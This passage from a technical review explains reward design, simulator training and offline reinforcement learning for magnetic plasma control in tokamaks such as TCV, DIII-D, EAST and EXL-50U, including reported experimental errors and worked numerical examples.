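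Making the reward stricter gradually was less successful. In the simple task, Tracey and colleagues reduced *bad* from 10 cm to 2.5 cm over six million updates, but the final shape error of 0.490 cm was not significantly better than with the original reward. They suspect that the critic could not adapt fast enough, because the same state earned a different reward at different times in training. The random noise in the actions also shrinks during training, so the policy was exploring less by the time the reward became strict. They call reward design "an art" and leave open whether a better structure could avoid the trade-off.

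Measurement error limits how much accuracy is worth asking for. Degrave and colleagues put the typical accuracy of TCV's reconstructed plasma boundary at 1 cm, five times the shape error in simulation with the stricter reward. On the real tokamak, the policy trained with the stricter reward had a larger shape error than one trained with the original reward and the same updated training software. Particle accelerators have the same problem. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (2025), which trained a controller for a Swiss cyclotron, set its threshold for success as a compromise between the noise in the beam measurements and the physicists' definition of a well-tuned beam.

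### Limits and termination penalties

Some goals are limits, such as the maximum current in a coil. The usual way to teach a limit is to end the episode and give a large negative reward when the policy violates it.

Ending the episode is not always enough to deter violations. In the water tank example, the reward is minus the temperature error, and the episode ends at 95 °C. Suppose an episode starts at 92 °C and the water cools by 1 °C a minute with the heater off. If the controller lets the water cool to 60 °C and holds it there, the discounted return with γ = 0.9 is about −223. If it turns the heater to full power and the water reaches 95 °C within a minute, the episode ends with a return of −35. The best policy is therefore to overheat the tank, unless the penalty for violating the limit is more than 188.

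The scores in the TCV reward are never negative, so a policy cannot gain by ending the episode early. Degrave and colleagues still add a large negative reward for termination. Felici's examples of termination conditions are a current exceeding its limit, the plasma being too far from its target, and the simulator failing to solve its equations. The simulator takes five steps per command, and the program checks the conditions at every step, so it also catches a violation that ends before the next command.

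One of the limits on TCV concerned the *edge safety factor*. The safety factor, q, is the number of times a magnetic field line goes around the plasma the long way for each time it goes around the short way. A higher plasma current lowers q. When q at the edge falls to about 2, large-scale instabilities can cause a disruption, and Adishchev and colleagues end their simulated EAST episodes when it drops below that value.

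The simulator used to train the EAST controller caps each coil's current at its rated 12.5 kA, regardless of the policy's output. One component of the reward stays at 1 until the most heavily loaded coil reaches 95% of its rating, then falls linearly to 0.05 at 100%. The episode ends if the difference between the highest and lowest currents in the central solenoid grows by more than 9.5 kA. In the three test discharges that Adishchev and colleagues describe in detail, the highest coil current was between 10.4 and 11.1 kA, the difference in the solenoid currents grew by at most 4.6 kA, and q at the edge stayed above 5.

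A gradual penalty like the one above 95% is useful because a termination penalty has little effect on earlier decisions. With a discount of 0.99, a penalty 500 steps in the future (50 ms on TCV) counts for only 0.7% of its value. If a coil's current drifts slowly towards its limit, the return barely reflects the danger until shortly before the violation, and by then reversing the drift may disturb the plasma.

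*Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* (2024) also treats limits as penalties. Its policy shuts down a discharge by reducing the plasma current to 2 MA. The reward contains a fixed amount for reaching this goal, a penalty for each limit that the user specifies, and a guide term for the current I in megaamperes:

−1 + 4/(e^(0.5I) + 2 + e^(−0.5I))

The guide term is −0.93 at 8 MA, −0.72 at 5 MA and −0.21 at 2 MA. Every reduction in current therefore increases the reward, so the policy can learn to lower the current without first reaching 2 MA by chance. But this term also rewards a fast reduction, so the penalties must be large enough to stop the policy from crossing a limit while lowering the current.

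### Keeping the policy where the simulator is accurate

A policy trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. If the simulated plasma is easier to control in some region than the real plasma, training will favour policies that go there. Degrave and colleagues knew of regions that their simulator represented poorly and used rewards and termination conditions to keep the policy away from them. They call this *learned-region avoidance*.

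The power supplies could stick at zero current. This fault was hard to model, so the designers added a reward component that discourages coil currents near zero. A current that changes sign must still pass through zero, and the policy learned to request a higher voltage there, so that the current crossed quickly and the supply did not stick. The reward thus compensated for a fault missing from the simulator, but this method works only for faults the designers already know about.

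A reward component can use quantities that no sensor on the machine measures, because only the training program calculates the reward. Tracey and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since designers can score the exact position of an X-point in the simulator without estimating it during a discharge. The disadvantage is that the penalties apply only during training. The policy has only learned to choose commands that avoided the limits in simulation, and when it runs on the tokamak it does not calculate whether it is about to break one.

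### Unexpected solutions

Degrave and colleagues recommend specifying as little as possible so that the algorithm can find its own solution. This worked well for "droplets", two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. The reward covered only each droplet's position and rising current, and the policy could adjust the droplets' shapes to keep them stable.

The same freedom can produce a plasma that the experimenter did not intend. In another experiment on TCV, the reward covered only the plasma's position and current. The policy took over the plasma and made it rounder, which eliminated the vertical instability. This was a good solution to the problem as stated, but an experimenter who wanted the better confinement of a tall plasma and forgot to include elongation in the reward would have got the wrong shape even though the policy scored well.

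At first, the reward also did not encourage similar currents in the two ohmic coils. The policies could drive the plasma current with different combinations of ohmic and poloidal field coils, whereas conventional controllers usually keep the two roles separate. Without that incentive, the policy tended to use other coils in place of one of the ohmic coils, which put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure. The plasma was under good control, so its behaviour would not have revealed the problem. The designers then added the reward component for the difference between the two ohmic coil currents.

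In the EAST study by Adishchev and colleagues, the problem was that the policy earned a high reward for keeping the small starting plasma against the inner wall. Suppose it earns 0.9 at every step for holding the plasma there. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is about 90. If a diverted plasma also earns 0.9 per step, a successful transition leaves the return at about 90 and a failed one ends the episode, so the policy gains nothing by attempting it.

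The designers therefore added 1 to the reward at every step of the diverted phase, which begins after ten observations of a diverted plasma with a current above 100 kA. In the example, a successful transition now earns a return of 190, so if a failed attempt earns nothing, attempting the transition is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 47%. The policy still has to discover the transition through exploration, but once it does, even a poorly controlled diverted plasma earns more per step than a perfectly controlled one against the wall.

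The trained policy made the transition, but it elongated the plasma much faster than the targets specified. In the three detailed test discharges, the elongation was already 1.8 after about 0.2 s, when the target was only about 1.3. The targets rose linearly from a circular plasma to between 1.83 and 1.95 at 0.6 s. Adishchev and colleagues saw this in almost all versions of the policy, with different training settings and random seeds. They suggest that a smooth and stable transition may require a special shape, and that the large bonus makes the other goals less important around that time.

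The reward's scoring supports the second part of this explanation. The study converts an error d into a score with 1/(1 + (d/m)²), where m, the error that scores one half, is 60 cm for the plasma's boundary. If the plasma is 23 cm from centre to side, an elongation of 1.8 instead of 1.3 puts its top about 12 cm too high, which still scores 0.96. An accurate shape was therefore worth only a few hundredths of a point per step, compared with a bonus of 1. The boundary could be up to 20 cm from its target before the episode ended, and even that error would score about 0.9.

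The bonus probably affected the timing as well. In all three discharges, whatever the final target, both X-points formed when the plasma current was about 100 kA, which is when the bonus becomes available. A designer who needed the plasma to follow the planned ramp could reduce m or the bonus, but the policy might then stay at the wall again. Adishchev and colleagues expect tighter margins and longer training to improve accuracy, and consider the present controller suitable for planning discharges but not for controlling them in real time.

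The reward also omitted the safety factor at the centre of the plasma, which settled between 0.5 and 0.6 in these simulations. In real tokamaks, a central value below 1 usually leads to repeated small collapses of the plasma's core, which keep the value from falling that far. The limit on the safety factor at the edge did not prevent the low central values in the simulations.

### Penalties and constraints

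A policy may break a limit and still score highest if it gains more reward elsewhere than it loses to the penalty. Suppose one policy scores 90 out of 100 and never causes a disruption, while another scores 95 before penalties but causes one in 2% of discharges. If each disruption subtracts 100 points, the riskier policy loses 2 points on average and still scores higher, 93 to 90. The safe policy scores higher only if the penalty is above 250 points. The designer cannot know this threshold in advance, because it depends on how much the riskier policies gain.

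A *constrained Markov decision process* separates the limit from the reward. The designer defines a cost c_t for each step, such as 1 when a disruption occurs and 0 otherwise, and a limit d. The algorithm then looks for the policy that achieves

the highest average of G, subject to the average of C ≤ d

where G is the return and C is the sum of the costs over an episode. With this cost, the average of C is the proportion of discharges that end in a disruption. The designer can set d directly from a budget such as the 1% of discharges that Lehnen proposed for ITER. If C were discounted like G, a disruption late in the discharge would count for almost nothing, so here the costs should have equal weight.

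A common way to solve this problem is to turn the constraint back into a penalty and let the algorithm adjust its weight, λ. The algorithm maximises the average of G − λ(C − d), raising λ while the average of C is above d and lowering it when the average is below d. In the example, λ would approach 250, the weight at which the two policies score equally. Near that value, a small change in λ changes which policy scores higher, so training can swing back and forth between them.

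The constraint limits only the average disruption rate. With d = 1%, it rules out the riskier policy in the example but allows choosing at random between the riskier and safe policies before each discharge. This mixture scores 92.5 on average and disrupts exactly 1% of discharges, so it meets the constraint and outscores the safe policy. That may be acceptable for a machine with a disruption budget, but not for one where a single failure would cause intolerable damage.

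Setting d to zero would rule out the mixture, but the algorithm can only estimate the average cost from a finite number of episodes. If a policy causes disruptions in 0.3% of episodes, there is still a 5% chance of seeing no disruptions in 1,000 episodes. A limit of zero may also be impossible to meet. If sensor noise or a change in the plasma can push it beyond recovery, every policy has some chance of failure.

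A stricter kind of constraint applies at every step. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) trains a controller for a simulated tokamak to bring two properties of the plasma to their targets while keeping q₉₅, the safety factor close to the edge, above a fixed bound at all times. The controller learned from control sequences produced by an earlier reinforcement learning policy, and 71% of the samples were unsafe. In the tests, it still complied fully with the bound, and it tracked the targets more accurately than the other methods that complied. This is good evidence that a controller can learn to stay within a limit from data that mostly violate it. But the tests covered only a simulated plasma, and q₉₅ could fall below the bound in a real tokamak if the plasma responded differently.

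Engineers can guarantee a limit on the real machine only for quantities they control directly. Software between the policy and the power supplies can limit every voltage command to the permitted range, however badly the policy performs. No such filter exists for the position of the plasma, which depends on the currents in all the coils and the vessel. Limiting the commands can even make the plasma harder to hold, because a coil already at full voltage cannot push harder when the plasma moves.

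## Training in a physics simulator

After writing a reward, the designer can train the policy in a simulator or on records of past discharges. Which works better depends mainly on what the policy has to control.

### Choosing between a simulator and records

A simulator suits magnetic control, which covers the plasma's current, position and shape. The coils and vessel obey circuit equations, and the magnetic force on the plasma balances its internal pressure almost instantly. Degrave and colleagues say that all present tokamaks follow these equations and that engineers routinely use them to design conventional controllers. Their main concern about TCV's archive was that it lacked some plasma shapes, and a simulator can produce data for those shapes.

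Pressure and rotation are harder to simulate because they depend on how turbulence carries heat and momentum out of the plasma. Char and colleagues considered simulators of these quantities slow and inaccurate, so they trained their controller for DIII-D's neutral beams using records from the machine's archive, which contains many examples of how a plasma responds to the beams.

The simulator can be crude if the task is simple. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* uses a linear model that treats the plasma as a rigid ring, which can move and change its current but not its shape. The paper's reasons for this choice are that full simulators are too slow for training, and that models learned purely from data need many discharges and often fail on other tokamaks.

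With this model, a million training steps of 1 ms each took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics card, or about two seconds of computing per second of plasma. TCV's simulator, which unlike this model calculates the plasma's shape, needs about five hours per second of plasma on one processor core. That is nearly 10,000 times as long, though on different hardware. However, a policy cannot learn to form an X-point using the rigid model.

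### What the TCV simulator includes

Degrave and colleagues trained their policies in a simulator called FGE. It advances in steps of 0.02 ms, and each step involves four calculations:

- The voltages on the coils, together with the effects of changing currents elsewhere, determine the new currents in the coils and the vessel.
- The Grad–Shafranov equation, which describes the balance between magnetic force and plasma pressure, gives the plasma's position and shape.
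- A circuit equation updates the total plasma current, treating the plasma as a single loop with a resistance and an inductance.
- The simulator calculates what TCV's magnetic sensors would measure, and these readings go to the policy.

FGE describes the plasma's pressure and current density by simple curves instead of calculating how heat and current spread through the plasma. The curves depend on the total current, the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure (β_p), and the safety factor at the centre (q_A), which determines how strongly the current concentrates there. β_p and q_A stay constant throughout an episode, whereas in a real discharge they change as the plasma heats up or cools. FGE also assumes that the plasma is the same all the way around the ring, so it cannot reproduce instabilities that vary around the ring.

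The simulation also has to include the equipment between the policy and the plasma. TCV filters its sensor signals before they reach the controller. Degrave and colleagues modeled this filtering as a time delay and Gaussian noise, which they estimated from a steady phase of real discharges. They gave the power supplies a fixed delay and a fixed voltage error, plus another error that changed randomly between episodes.

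A policy trained without simulated delays could be useless on the real machine. The displacement of TCV's tallest plasma doubles every half a millisecond, so if the total delay were that long, the policy would respond to a displacement half as large as the current one.

### Domain randomisation

Even with the right equations, the simulator may have the wrong numbers. A plasma's resistance depends on its temperature and impurities, so it varies between discharges, and nobody knows its exact value in advance. *Domain randomisation* varies such parameters during training, so that the policy cannot rely on one set of values. The algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises

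J(π) = E_ξ[ E[G | π, ξ] ]

where ξ is a random set of simulator parameters, G is the return and E means the average.

At the start of each episode, Degrave and colleagues drew new values for the plasma's resistance, β_p and q_A. They took the ranges from experimental data and used a log-uniform distribution, which makes a value between 1 and 2 as likely as one between 2 and 4. No sensor on TCV measures these values directly, so the policy did not receive them and had to learn commands that worked for every combination.

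This can make a policy more robust but less accurate. As an invented example, suppose the plasma is 4 mm from its target, and each volt moves it 1 mm in the simulator. The best policy applies 4 volts in the opposite direction and removes the error in one step. If each volt moves the real plasma 2.5 mm, the same policy overshoots to −6 mm, then to +9 mm, and the error keeps growing.

A policy trained on responses between 0.5 and 2.5 mm per volt might apply only two thirds of a volt for each millimetre of error. At 2.5 mm per volt, the error now shrinks from 4 mm to −2.7 mm and then to 1.8 mm. But at the expected 1 mm per volt, the first step leaves an error of 1.3 mm, whereas the original policy would have removed the error completely.

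*Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov et al., 2026) measured this trade-off for broken sensors on DIII-D. At the start of each training episode, the researchers' program switched off each of 114 magnetic sensors with a fixed probability. They then tested the policies in simulation, switching off the 33 sensors (29%) that were actually unavailable at DIII-D.

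A policy trained with a 10% failure probability had an average shape error of 5.4 cm, compared with 4.1 cm for one trained with 30%. A policy trained for exactly those 33 failures reached 3.4 cm, so training for any combination of failures added about 0.7 cm of error. Training with 50% lowered the average error slightly, to 3.9 cm, but the policy lost the diverted plasma for some of the 120 target shapes.

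Randomisation can close the part of the sim-to-real gap that comes from wrong parameter values, but it cannot prepare a policy for an effect that the simulator does not produce with any values. One such effect was the sticking of TCV's power supplies, which the designers had to handle through the reward.

### The two networks

TCV's control computer has 50 microseconds to calculate each command, so the policy network has to be small. It has 266,280 parameters and no memory, so its commands depend only on the present readings and targets.

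The critic has no such time limit. Degrave and colleagues gave it 718,337 adjustable numbers and a *recurrent* layer, which carries information from one step to the next. This memory is useful because one set of readings does not fully describe the plasma. It may not yet show the effect of a recent command, and it does not show the resistance directly, but a sequence of readings contains some information about both.

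The critic's memory mattered more than its size. Training with a memoryless critic about as large as the policy produced a notably worse controller. Even when enlarged to 3.4 million parameters, the memoryless critic did not match the smaller recurrent one.

The 5,000 parallel simulators were less essential. Degrave and colleagues found that far fewer gave similar performance on the basic task of stabilising a plasma, though training took moderately longer.

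### Results on TCV

The trained policies ran on TCV without further adjustment. In the basic test, the policy took control 87 ms into the discharge and held the plasma current at 110 kA. It then raised the current to 150 kA, increased the elongation from 1.24 to 1.44, moved the plasma vertically by 10 cm and formed a diverted plasma. Finally, it restored the original shape and lowered the current to 70 kA.

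Degrave and colleagues regarded errors of up to 5 kA in current and 2 cm in shape as reasonable. The table gives root-mean-square errors, which weight large errors more heavily than a plain average does.

| Experiment | Plasma current error | Shape error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic test | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm | |
| Elongation of 1.9 | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm | Elongation: 0.018 |
| ITER-like shape with beam heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm | |
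| Negative triangularity | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm | Triangularity: 0.070 |
| Snowflake | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm | X-points: 3.7 cm |

All five experiments met both targets, but each row describes a single discharge, which is weak evidence of reliability. The differences between the shape errors are also uncertain because they are smaller than the 1 cm accuracy of TCV's reconstructed boundary.

The beam-heated experiment tested the policy's robustness to changes that FGE does not model. Heating took the plasma into *H-mode*, a state that holds heat better and has a steep pressure gradient at the edge. β_p rose to 1.12 during the discharge but had stayed constant within each training episode. The policy still kept the plasma in place, which suggests it did not need an accurate model of the heating.

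*Triangularity* measures how far the top and bottom of the plasma lean towards the hole in the ring. The target was −0.8, so the top and bottom had to lean strongly outwards. Physicists are interested in plasmas with this shape because they hold heat well without the steep edge gradient of H-mode.

The policy was least accurate, relative to the goal, on the snowflake configuration. It brought the two X-points from 34 cm apart to 6.6 cm apart, but the root-mean-square error in their positions was 3.7 cm, more than half the final distance.

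Another policy held the two droplets for the full 200 ms of the test. For this task, the simulator treated the plasma as having no pressure and used an older equation for its current. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably control droplets too, but only after much more design work.

### Steady-state errors

Some quantities settled at the wrong value. In the beam-heated experiment, for example, the elongation had a lasting error. Tracey and colleagues also found a significant bias in the plasma current with the earlier policies. A memoryless policy cannot correct such an error the way a PID controller does, because it keeps no record of how long the error has lasted.

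One option is to give the policy a recurrent layer too. Degrave and colleagues warn that it might then learn to depend on details of the simulator and perform worse on TCV. Tracey and colleagues instead calculated the average error in the plasma current since the start and gave it to the policy as an extra input:

ē_t = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_t)/t

where e_i is the error at step i. In three simulated training runs, this considerably reduced the bias in the current, while the shape errors were slightly higher.

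The average corrects errors less strongly than the integral in a PID controller. Suppose the current stays 2 kA below its target. The integral grows at every step and raises the voltage until the error disappears, but the average stays at 2 kA. The average also responds slowly late in a discharge. After 9,000 steps without an error, 1,000 steps with an error of 2 kA raise it to only 0.2 kA. Tracey and colleagues used the average because it keeps the network's input within a manageable range, and they suggest giving recent errors more weight as an alternative.

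### Faster training

Training was slow partly because every episode started from the beginning of the task. The policy had to get through the earlier phases in the slow simulator before it could train on forming a diverted plasma.

Tracey and colleagues divided the task into *chunks*. Some simulators ran the whole discharge, while others started at a later phase, so the policy could train on all phases from the start. With three chunks, it reached a score of 96 out of 100 in about 10 hours, compared with 40 hours without chunking.

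Each chunk needs a starting plasma, so another program calculated coil currents that would produce the required shape. It ignored the currents induced in the vessel, so the start of one chunk did not necessarily match the end of the previous one. A policy could also learn to let the coil currents rise too fast, since the next chunk would reset them. Training on whole discharges discourages this, and Tracey and colleagues usually used 25–50% of the simulators for it. A policy trained with three chunks ran on TCV without noticeable side effects.

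Starting from an earlier policy can also save training time. Tracey and colleagues tested a policy trained for a plasma current of 150 kA on other target currents without retraining it. Its score fell from 98.5 to 94.7 at 160 kA, to 89.9 at 170 kA and to 76.7 at 100 kA. For all three new targets, training further from this policy was faster than training from scratch.

Changes in position were harder. When the target moved down by 2 cm, the old policy still scored 97.3 without further training, but at 20 cm it scored 33.5 because it could not form the diverted plasma. Training it further helped at 2 cm and in two of three runs at 10 cm. At 20 cm, this was worse than starting from scratch, presumably because the policy had to unlearn too much.

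Tracey and colleagues made the simulator two to three times faster by allowing a larger numerical error when it solved its equations. The larger error had no significant effect on the simulated control.

### How much simulated accuracy carries over

The 2023 experiments also compared the same policies in simulation and on TCV. These are the results for the simple task of holding a low-elongation plasma:

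| Policy | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm |
| Updated training software | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm |
| Updated software and stricter reward | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm |

The updated software roughly halved the error in simulation and reduced it by 42% on the tokamak. The stricter reward then reduced the error further in simulation but not on the tokamak. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistivity was near the edge of the range used in training and that the policy trained with the stricter reward was less robust to such values. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because each policy was tested in only one discharge and the last two TCV results differed by less than 2 mm.

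The snowflake had a larger gap. A stricter reward reduced the simulated X-point error from 3.46 cm to 0.27 cm, or by 92%. On TCV the error fell from 3.66 cm to 1.74 cm, or by 52%. (The paper's text gives 59.7%, which does not match the errors in its own table.)

The more accurate policy also lost control of the plasma. It brought the X-points to within 6.7 cm of each other, but the plasma then began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 s after the handover. The 1.74 cm error covers only the time before the policy lost control, so it is a poor guide to whether the controller is ready for use. Tracey and colleagues conclude that the sim-to-real gap is close to outweighing further improvements in simulation.

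### DIII-D

*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first such controller to run on DIII-D. The controller reads the magnetic sensors directly and commands 18 shaping coils 4,000 times a second. Training took less than 24 hours on a small computing cluster. The simulator, NSFsim, adds a model of heat and particle transport to the magnetic equations.

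They randomised the plasma's temperature and pressure in two ways. For the first group of policies, each episode began with a random central electron temperature between 1,000 and 5,000 electronvolts (roughly 12 to 58 million °C). The simulator included no beam heating, so the plasma cooled during the episode. On DIII-D, one of these policies kept the plasma's centre in place during a 3-second test, much longer than its training episodes. But the real plasma had more heating than the reference discharge, and the outer boundary moved significantly closer to the wall.

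For the second group, Subbotin and colleagues took temperature and density profiles from real discharges and multiplied them by a random factor of up to 4, held constant throughout each episode. These policies kept the shape within about 1.5 cm of its target and the centre within 1 cm. Changes in beam power and injections of frozen fuel pellets had no visible effect on the positions of the centre and X-point. The new randomisation probably explains much of the improvement, although the second group also trained on a different reference discharge.

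Both groups were trained to hold a fixed shape. Sorokin and colleagues combined a simulator with records to train a single policy to follow a changing shape. Random target shapes would have included many that the machine could not make, so they selected 120 varied shapes from more than 329,000 reconstructed DIII-D plasmas. During training, they switched to a new target every 0.25 s.

They tested the policy in NSFsim, in an independent simulator called GSevolve and on DIII-D. In discharge 205576 it had to hold a fixed shape, and in 205580 it had to move the X-point inwards by 5 cm. Each entry gives the average shape error followed by the X-point error:

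| Task | NSFsim | GSevolve | DIII-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205576, fixed shape | 4.02 / 1.03 cm | 4.50 / 2.76 cm | 3.41 / 6.91 cm |
| 205580, before the move | 4.19 / 1.47 cm | 3.42 / 2.50 cm | 2.58 / 2.80 cm |
| 205580, after the move | 5.59 / 2.08 cm | 3.73 / 2.63 cm | 3.16 / 4.15 cm |

The average shape error was smaller on the tokamak than in either simulator, but the X-point error was larger, at 6.91 cm. Someone who measured only the shape error could therefore have concluded that there was no gap between simulation and the tokamak. The second simulator did not reveal the larger X-point error either. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that DIII-D's raw sensor readings may contain a constant offset. The conventional system's reconstruction program corrects for such offsets, but the policy uses the raw readings.

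DIII-D's conventional controller was more accurate than the learned policy in GSevolve, with a shape error of 1.87 cm in the first task compared with 4.50 cm. Engineers had tuned the conventional controller for that kind of plasma. The learned policy's advantage is that it can keep working when sensors are missing.

### EAST and EXL-50U

The EAST controller of Adishchev and colleagues has run only in simulation. In two of their three detailed test discharges, it held the plasma current within 2 to 3 kA of its target and the boundary within 2.4 to 3.9 cm on average. The X-points were 5 to 10 cm from their targets. In the third discharge, the current settled 13 kA above its target.

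The controller was much less reliable at high current. It kept the plasma diverted to the end of the episode in 73% of tests with a target between 200 and 250 kA, but in only 28% of those with a target between 300 and 350 kA. Adishchev and colleagues believe that some of the harder targets are impossible to reach without extra heating. They also cite work on EAST by Zhang and colleagues (2026) as a demonstration of magnetic control by reinforcement learning, but they do not say how accurate the control was or whether the work involved the real tokamak.

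Two controllers trained on simple linear models have run on EXL-50U. The one described in *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* controlled a limited plasma for 650 ms. The plasma current differed from its 500 kA target by about 6 kA on average. A PID controller had the same average error in a similar discharge, but a smaller maximum error (19 kA against 32 kA). The learned policy controlled radial position more accurately, with an average error of 5 mm against the PID controller's 16 mm.

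A conventional loop still handled the fast vertical control because the policy could not compute commands quickly enough. The policy also could not fully sustain a diverted plasma, which is unsurprising given its rigid model.

Xing and colleagues trained a policy to control only the plasma's vertical position. Their simulator uses measurements from a real discharge and updates the plasma's response every 10 ms. To make it behave like the machine in two test discharges, they had to multiply the simulated position reading by 2.3 and 2.6 respectively and add realistic noise. Without these corrections, one simulated plasma tended to swing widely or go out of control, although the real one had only oscillated.

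The policy then kept the plasma stable on EXL-50U during its control periods in more than ten discharges. Xing and colleagues analysed seven of these over 100 ms each and found average errors of typically 1 to 5 mm. The PID controller was about as accurate in the preceding 100 ms but used more voltage.

In one discharge, the policy was still controlling the plasma when the plasma current began to fall at the end. The plasma drifted from its target and its oscillations grew, because its response no longer matched the model used in training. Xing and colleagues expect that controlling this phase will require a more robust policy or new estimates of the plasma's response during the discharge.

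## Learning from past records without trying new actions

Simulators are weakest for plasma pressure and rotation, so engineers could train controllers for these on recorded discharges instead. An ordinary actor–critic algorithm often learns a bad policy from such records, even from a large dataset, because it can't test its value estimates by trying new actions.

### Why untried actions look good

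A value update moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′). The state s, action a, reward r and next state s′ come from the records, but the next action a′ comes from the policy in training and may be one that no operator ever took in that state. The critic still outputs a value for that action, but there is no record to check it against. Levine and colleagues call this problem *distribution shift*, because the critic is trained on one distribution of actions and is used to evaluate another.

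Suppose operators always took the same action in a certain state. That action is worth 1, and the critic has enough data to estimate its value accurately. Five untried actions are worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the five has an 84% chance of looking worse than the recorded action, so all five look worse in 42% of cases (0.841⁵). In the other 58%, at least one untried action looks better. If the policy takes the action with the highest estimate, that estimate averages 1.35, but the actual return averages 0.42.

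The bias arises even though the errors average zero, because the policy picks an untried action only when its error is large and positive. With 20 untried actions instead of five, at least one looks better 97% of the time. When the action is a voltage or beam power that can take any value in a range, there are infinitely many untried actions, and training pushes the actor towards those the critic overrates.

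On a machine or in a simulator, this mistake corrects itself. The policy tries the overrated action and receives 0, so the estimate falls. With fixed records, the estimate stays high, and later updates spread the error to the estimates for other states.

To see how the error spreads, suppose every state in a discharge offers the same choice, with each untried action worth 1 less than the recorded one. In the last state, the highest estimate is on average 0.35 too high. The update for the state before it passes on γ times this excess, and choosing the highest estimate there adds another 0.35. If the estimates for untried actions rise along with those for recorded ones, the excess after n states is

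0.35(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹)

With γ = 0.99, this is more than 3 after 10 states and about 22 after 100, and it approaches 35 as the number of states grows. The real difference between a good and a bad action is still only 1.

Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows a similar decline. An actor–critic algorithm learned to control a simulated running robot from fixed data. Its return improved, then fell sharply as training continued, and a larger dataset generally did not prevent the fall. Engineers could stop training at the peak if they could test the policy on the machine, but they cannot locate the peak from the records alone.

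Distribution shift also affects the finished policy, whose actions can take the machine into states that the records do not cover. Limiting how far each action may depart from recorded behaviour helps, but the guarantee is weak. If ε is the largest departure permitted in any one state and γ is the discount factor, the bound on the difference between the states visited and those recorded grows as ε/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000ε for γ = 0.99. Levine and colleagues consider this bound very loose in practice.

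Ordinary value learning sometimes works on recorded data. Levine and colleagues cite a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 recorded attempts, although further trials on the robot still improved it considerably. They also note that no action would be unfamiliar if the recorded actions were uniformly random. Tokamak records are very different because operators choose commands they expect to work.

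### Staying close to recorded actions

The simplest remedy is to reward the policy for imitating the records. *Efficient Robotic Manipulation Through Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning and Goal-Aware State Information* (2021) describes TD3+BC, a method by Fujimoto and Gu, as a minimalist version of this idea. TD3 is an actor–critic algorithm, and BC stands for behaviour cloning, or imitation. The policy π maximises the average over the records of

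λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action in state s. The weight λ equals a constant α divided by the average size of Q, so that the balance does not depend on the units of the reward.

Consider a heater with a power between 0 and 1, for which the recorded setting is 0.5. The critic's estimate wrongly increases with power, rising by 2 from zero to full power. With λ = 0.1, the formula is highest at a power of 0.6, so the critic's error moves the policy only slightly. With λ = 1, the policy goes to full power.

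The imitation term can also make the policy worse. If operators used a power of 0.2 in half of the records and 0.8 in the other half, the term favours 0.5, which may not appear in any record. Levine and colleagues raise a related objection to penalties that compare how often the policy and the operators take each action. If the recorded actions were random, such a penalty would keep the policy partly random, even though the data cover every action. They suggest restricting the policy to actions that occur in the data, however rarely, so that it can always choose the best of them.

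### Lowering doubtful values, or never using them

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) changes the critic instead of the actor. Its training minimises the average over the records of

α[log Σ exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)] + ½(Q(s, a) − y)²

where the sum runs over all possible actions b, a is the recorded action and y = r + γQ(s′, a′) is the usual target. The bracket lowers high estimates in general and raises the estimate for the recorded action.

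In the example with six actions, suppose the critic estimates 1 for the recorded action and 1.8, 0.3, −0.2, −0.9 and −1.0 for the others. The logarithm pushes each estimate down in proportion to its share of the sum of exponentials, which is 52% for the overrated action at 1.8 and 3% for the lowest one. The recorded action's share is 23%, but the term −Q(s, a) pushes its estimate up with a strength of 100%, for a net upward push of 77%. The overrated action's estimate therefore soon falls below the recorded action's, while the second part of the formula keeps the recorded action's estimate near its target.

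*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes such methods as learning a lower bound on the true value. The bound helps keep the policy from choosing overrated actions, but it also keeps it from finding untried actions that are better. If α is too large, the policy just repeats what the operators did.

*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) avoids asking the critic about unrecorded actions during training. It learns a separate value V(s) by minimising the average over the records of

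w(Q(s, a) − V(s))²

where w is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s), and 1 − τ if it is below. It then moves Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′), which requires no next action.

The setting τ determines whether V(s) represents average or good recorded behaviour. If operators took two actions equally often in a state, one worth 0 and one worth 1, the formula gives V = τ. With τ = 0.5, V is the average of the two values, and with τ = 0.9 it is close to the higher value.

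IQL learns its policy by imitating the recorded actions, each weighted by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). With β = 3, the action worth 1 gets e³ (about 20) times the weight of the action worth 0. IQL can thus combine the best parts of different discharges, but it has little basis for choosing an action better than any in the records.

The survey also describes methods that evaluate the recorded behaviour once and improve on it once. This prevents errors from accumulating over repeated updates, but it also limits the possible improvement.

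### Learning a dynamics model

Another option is to train the policy inside a dynamics model, where it can try actions that no operator took. The policy can learn to exploit the model's errors, as it can with a physics simulator. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Farre Kaga et al., 2026) describes this *model exploitation* as a policy performing well in simulation but failing on the real system.

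Long predictions make the problem worse, because the model receives its own predicted state as the input for the next step. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.01 and multiplies the existing error by g. After t steps the error is

0.01(gᵗ − 1)/(g − 1)

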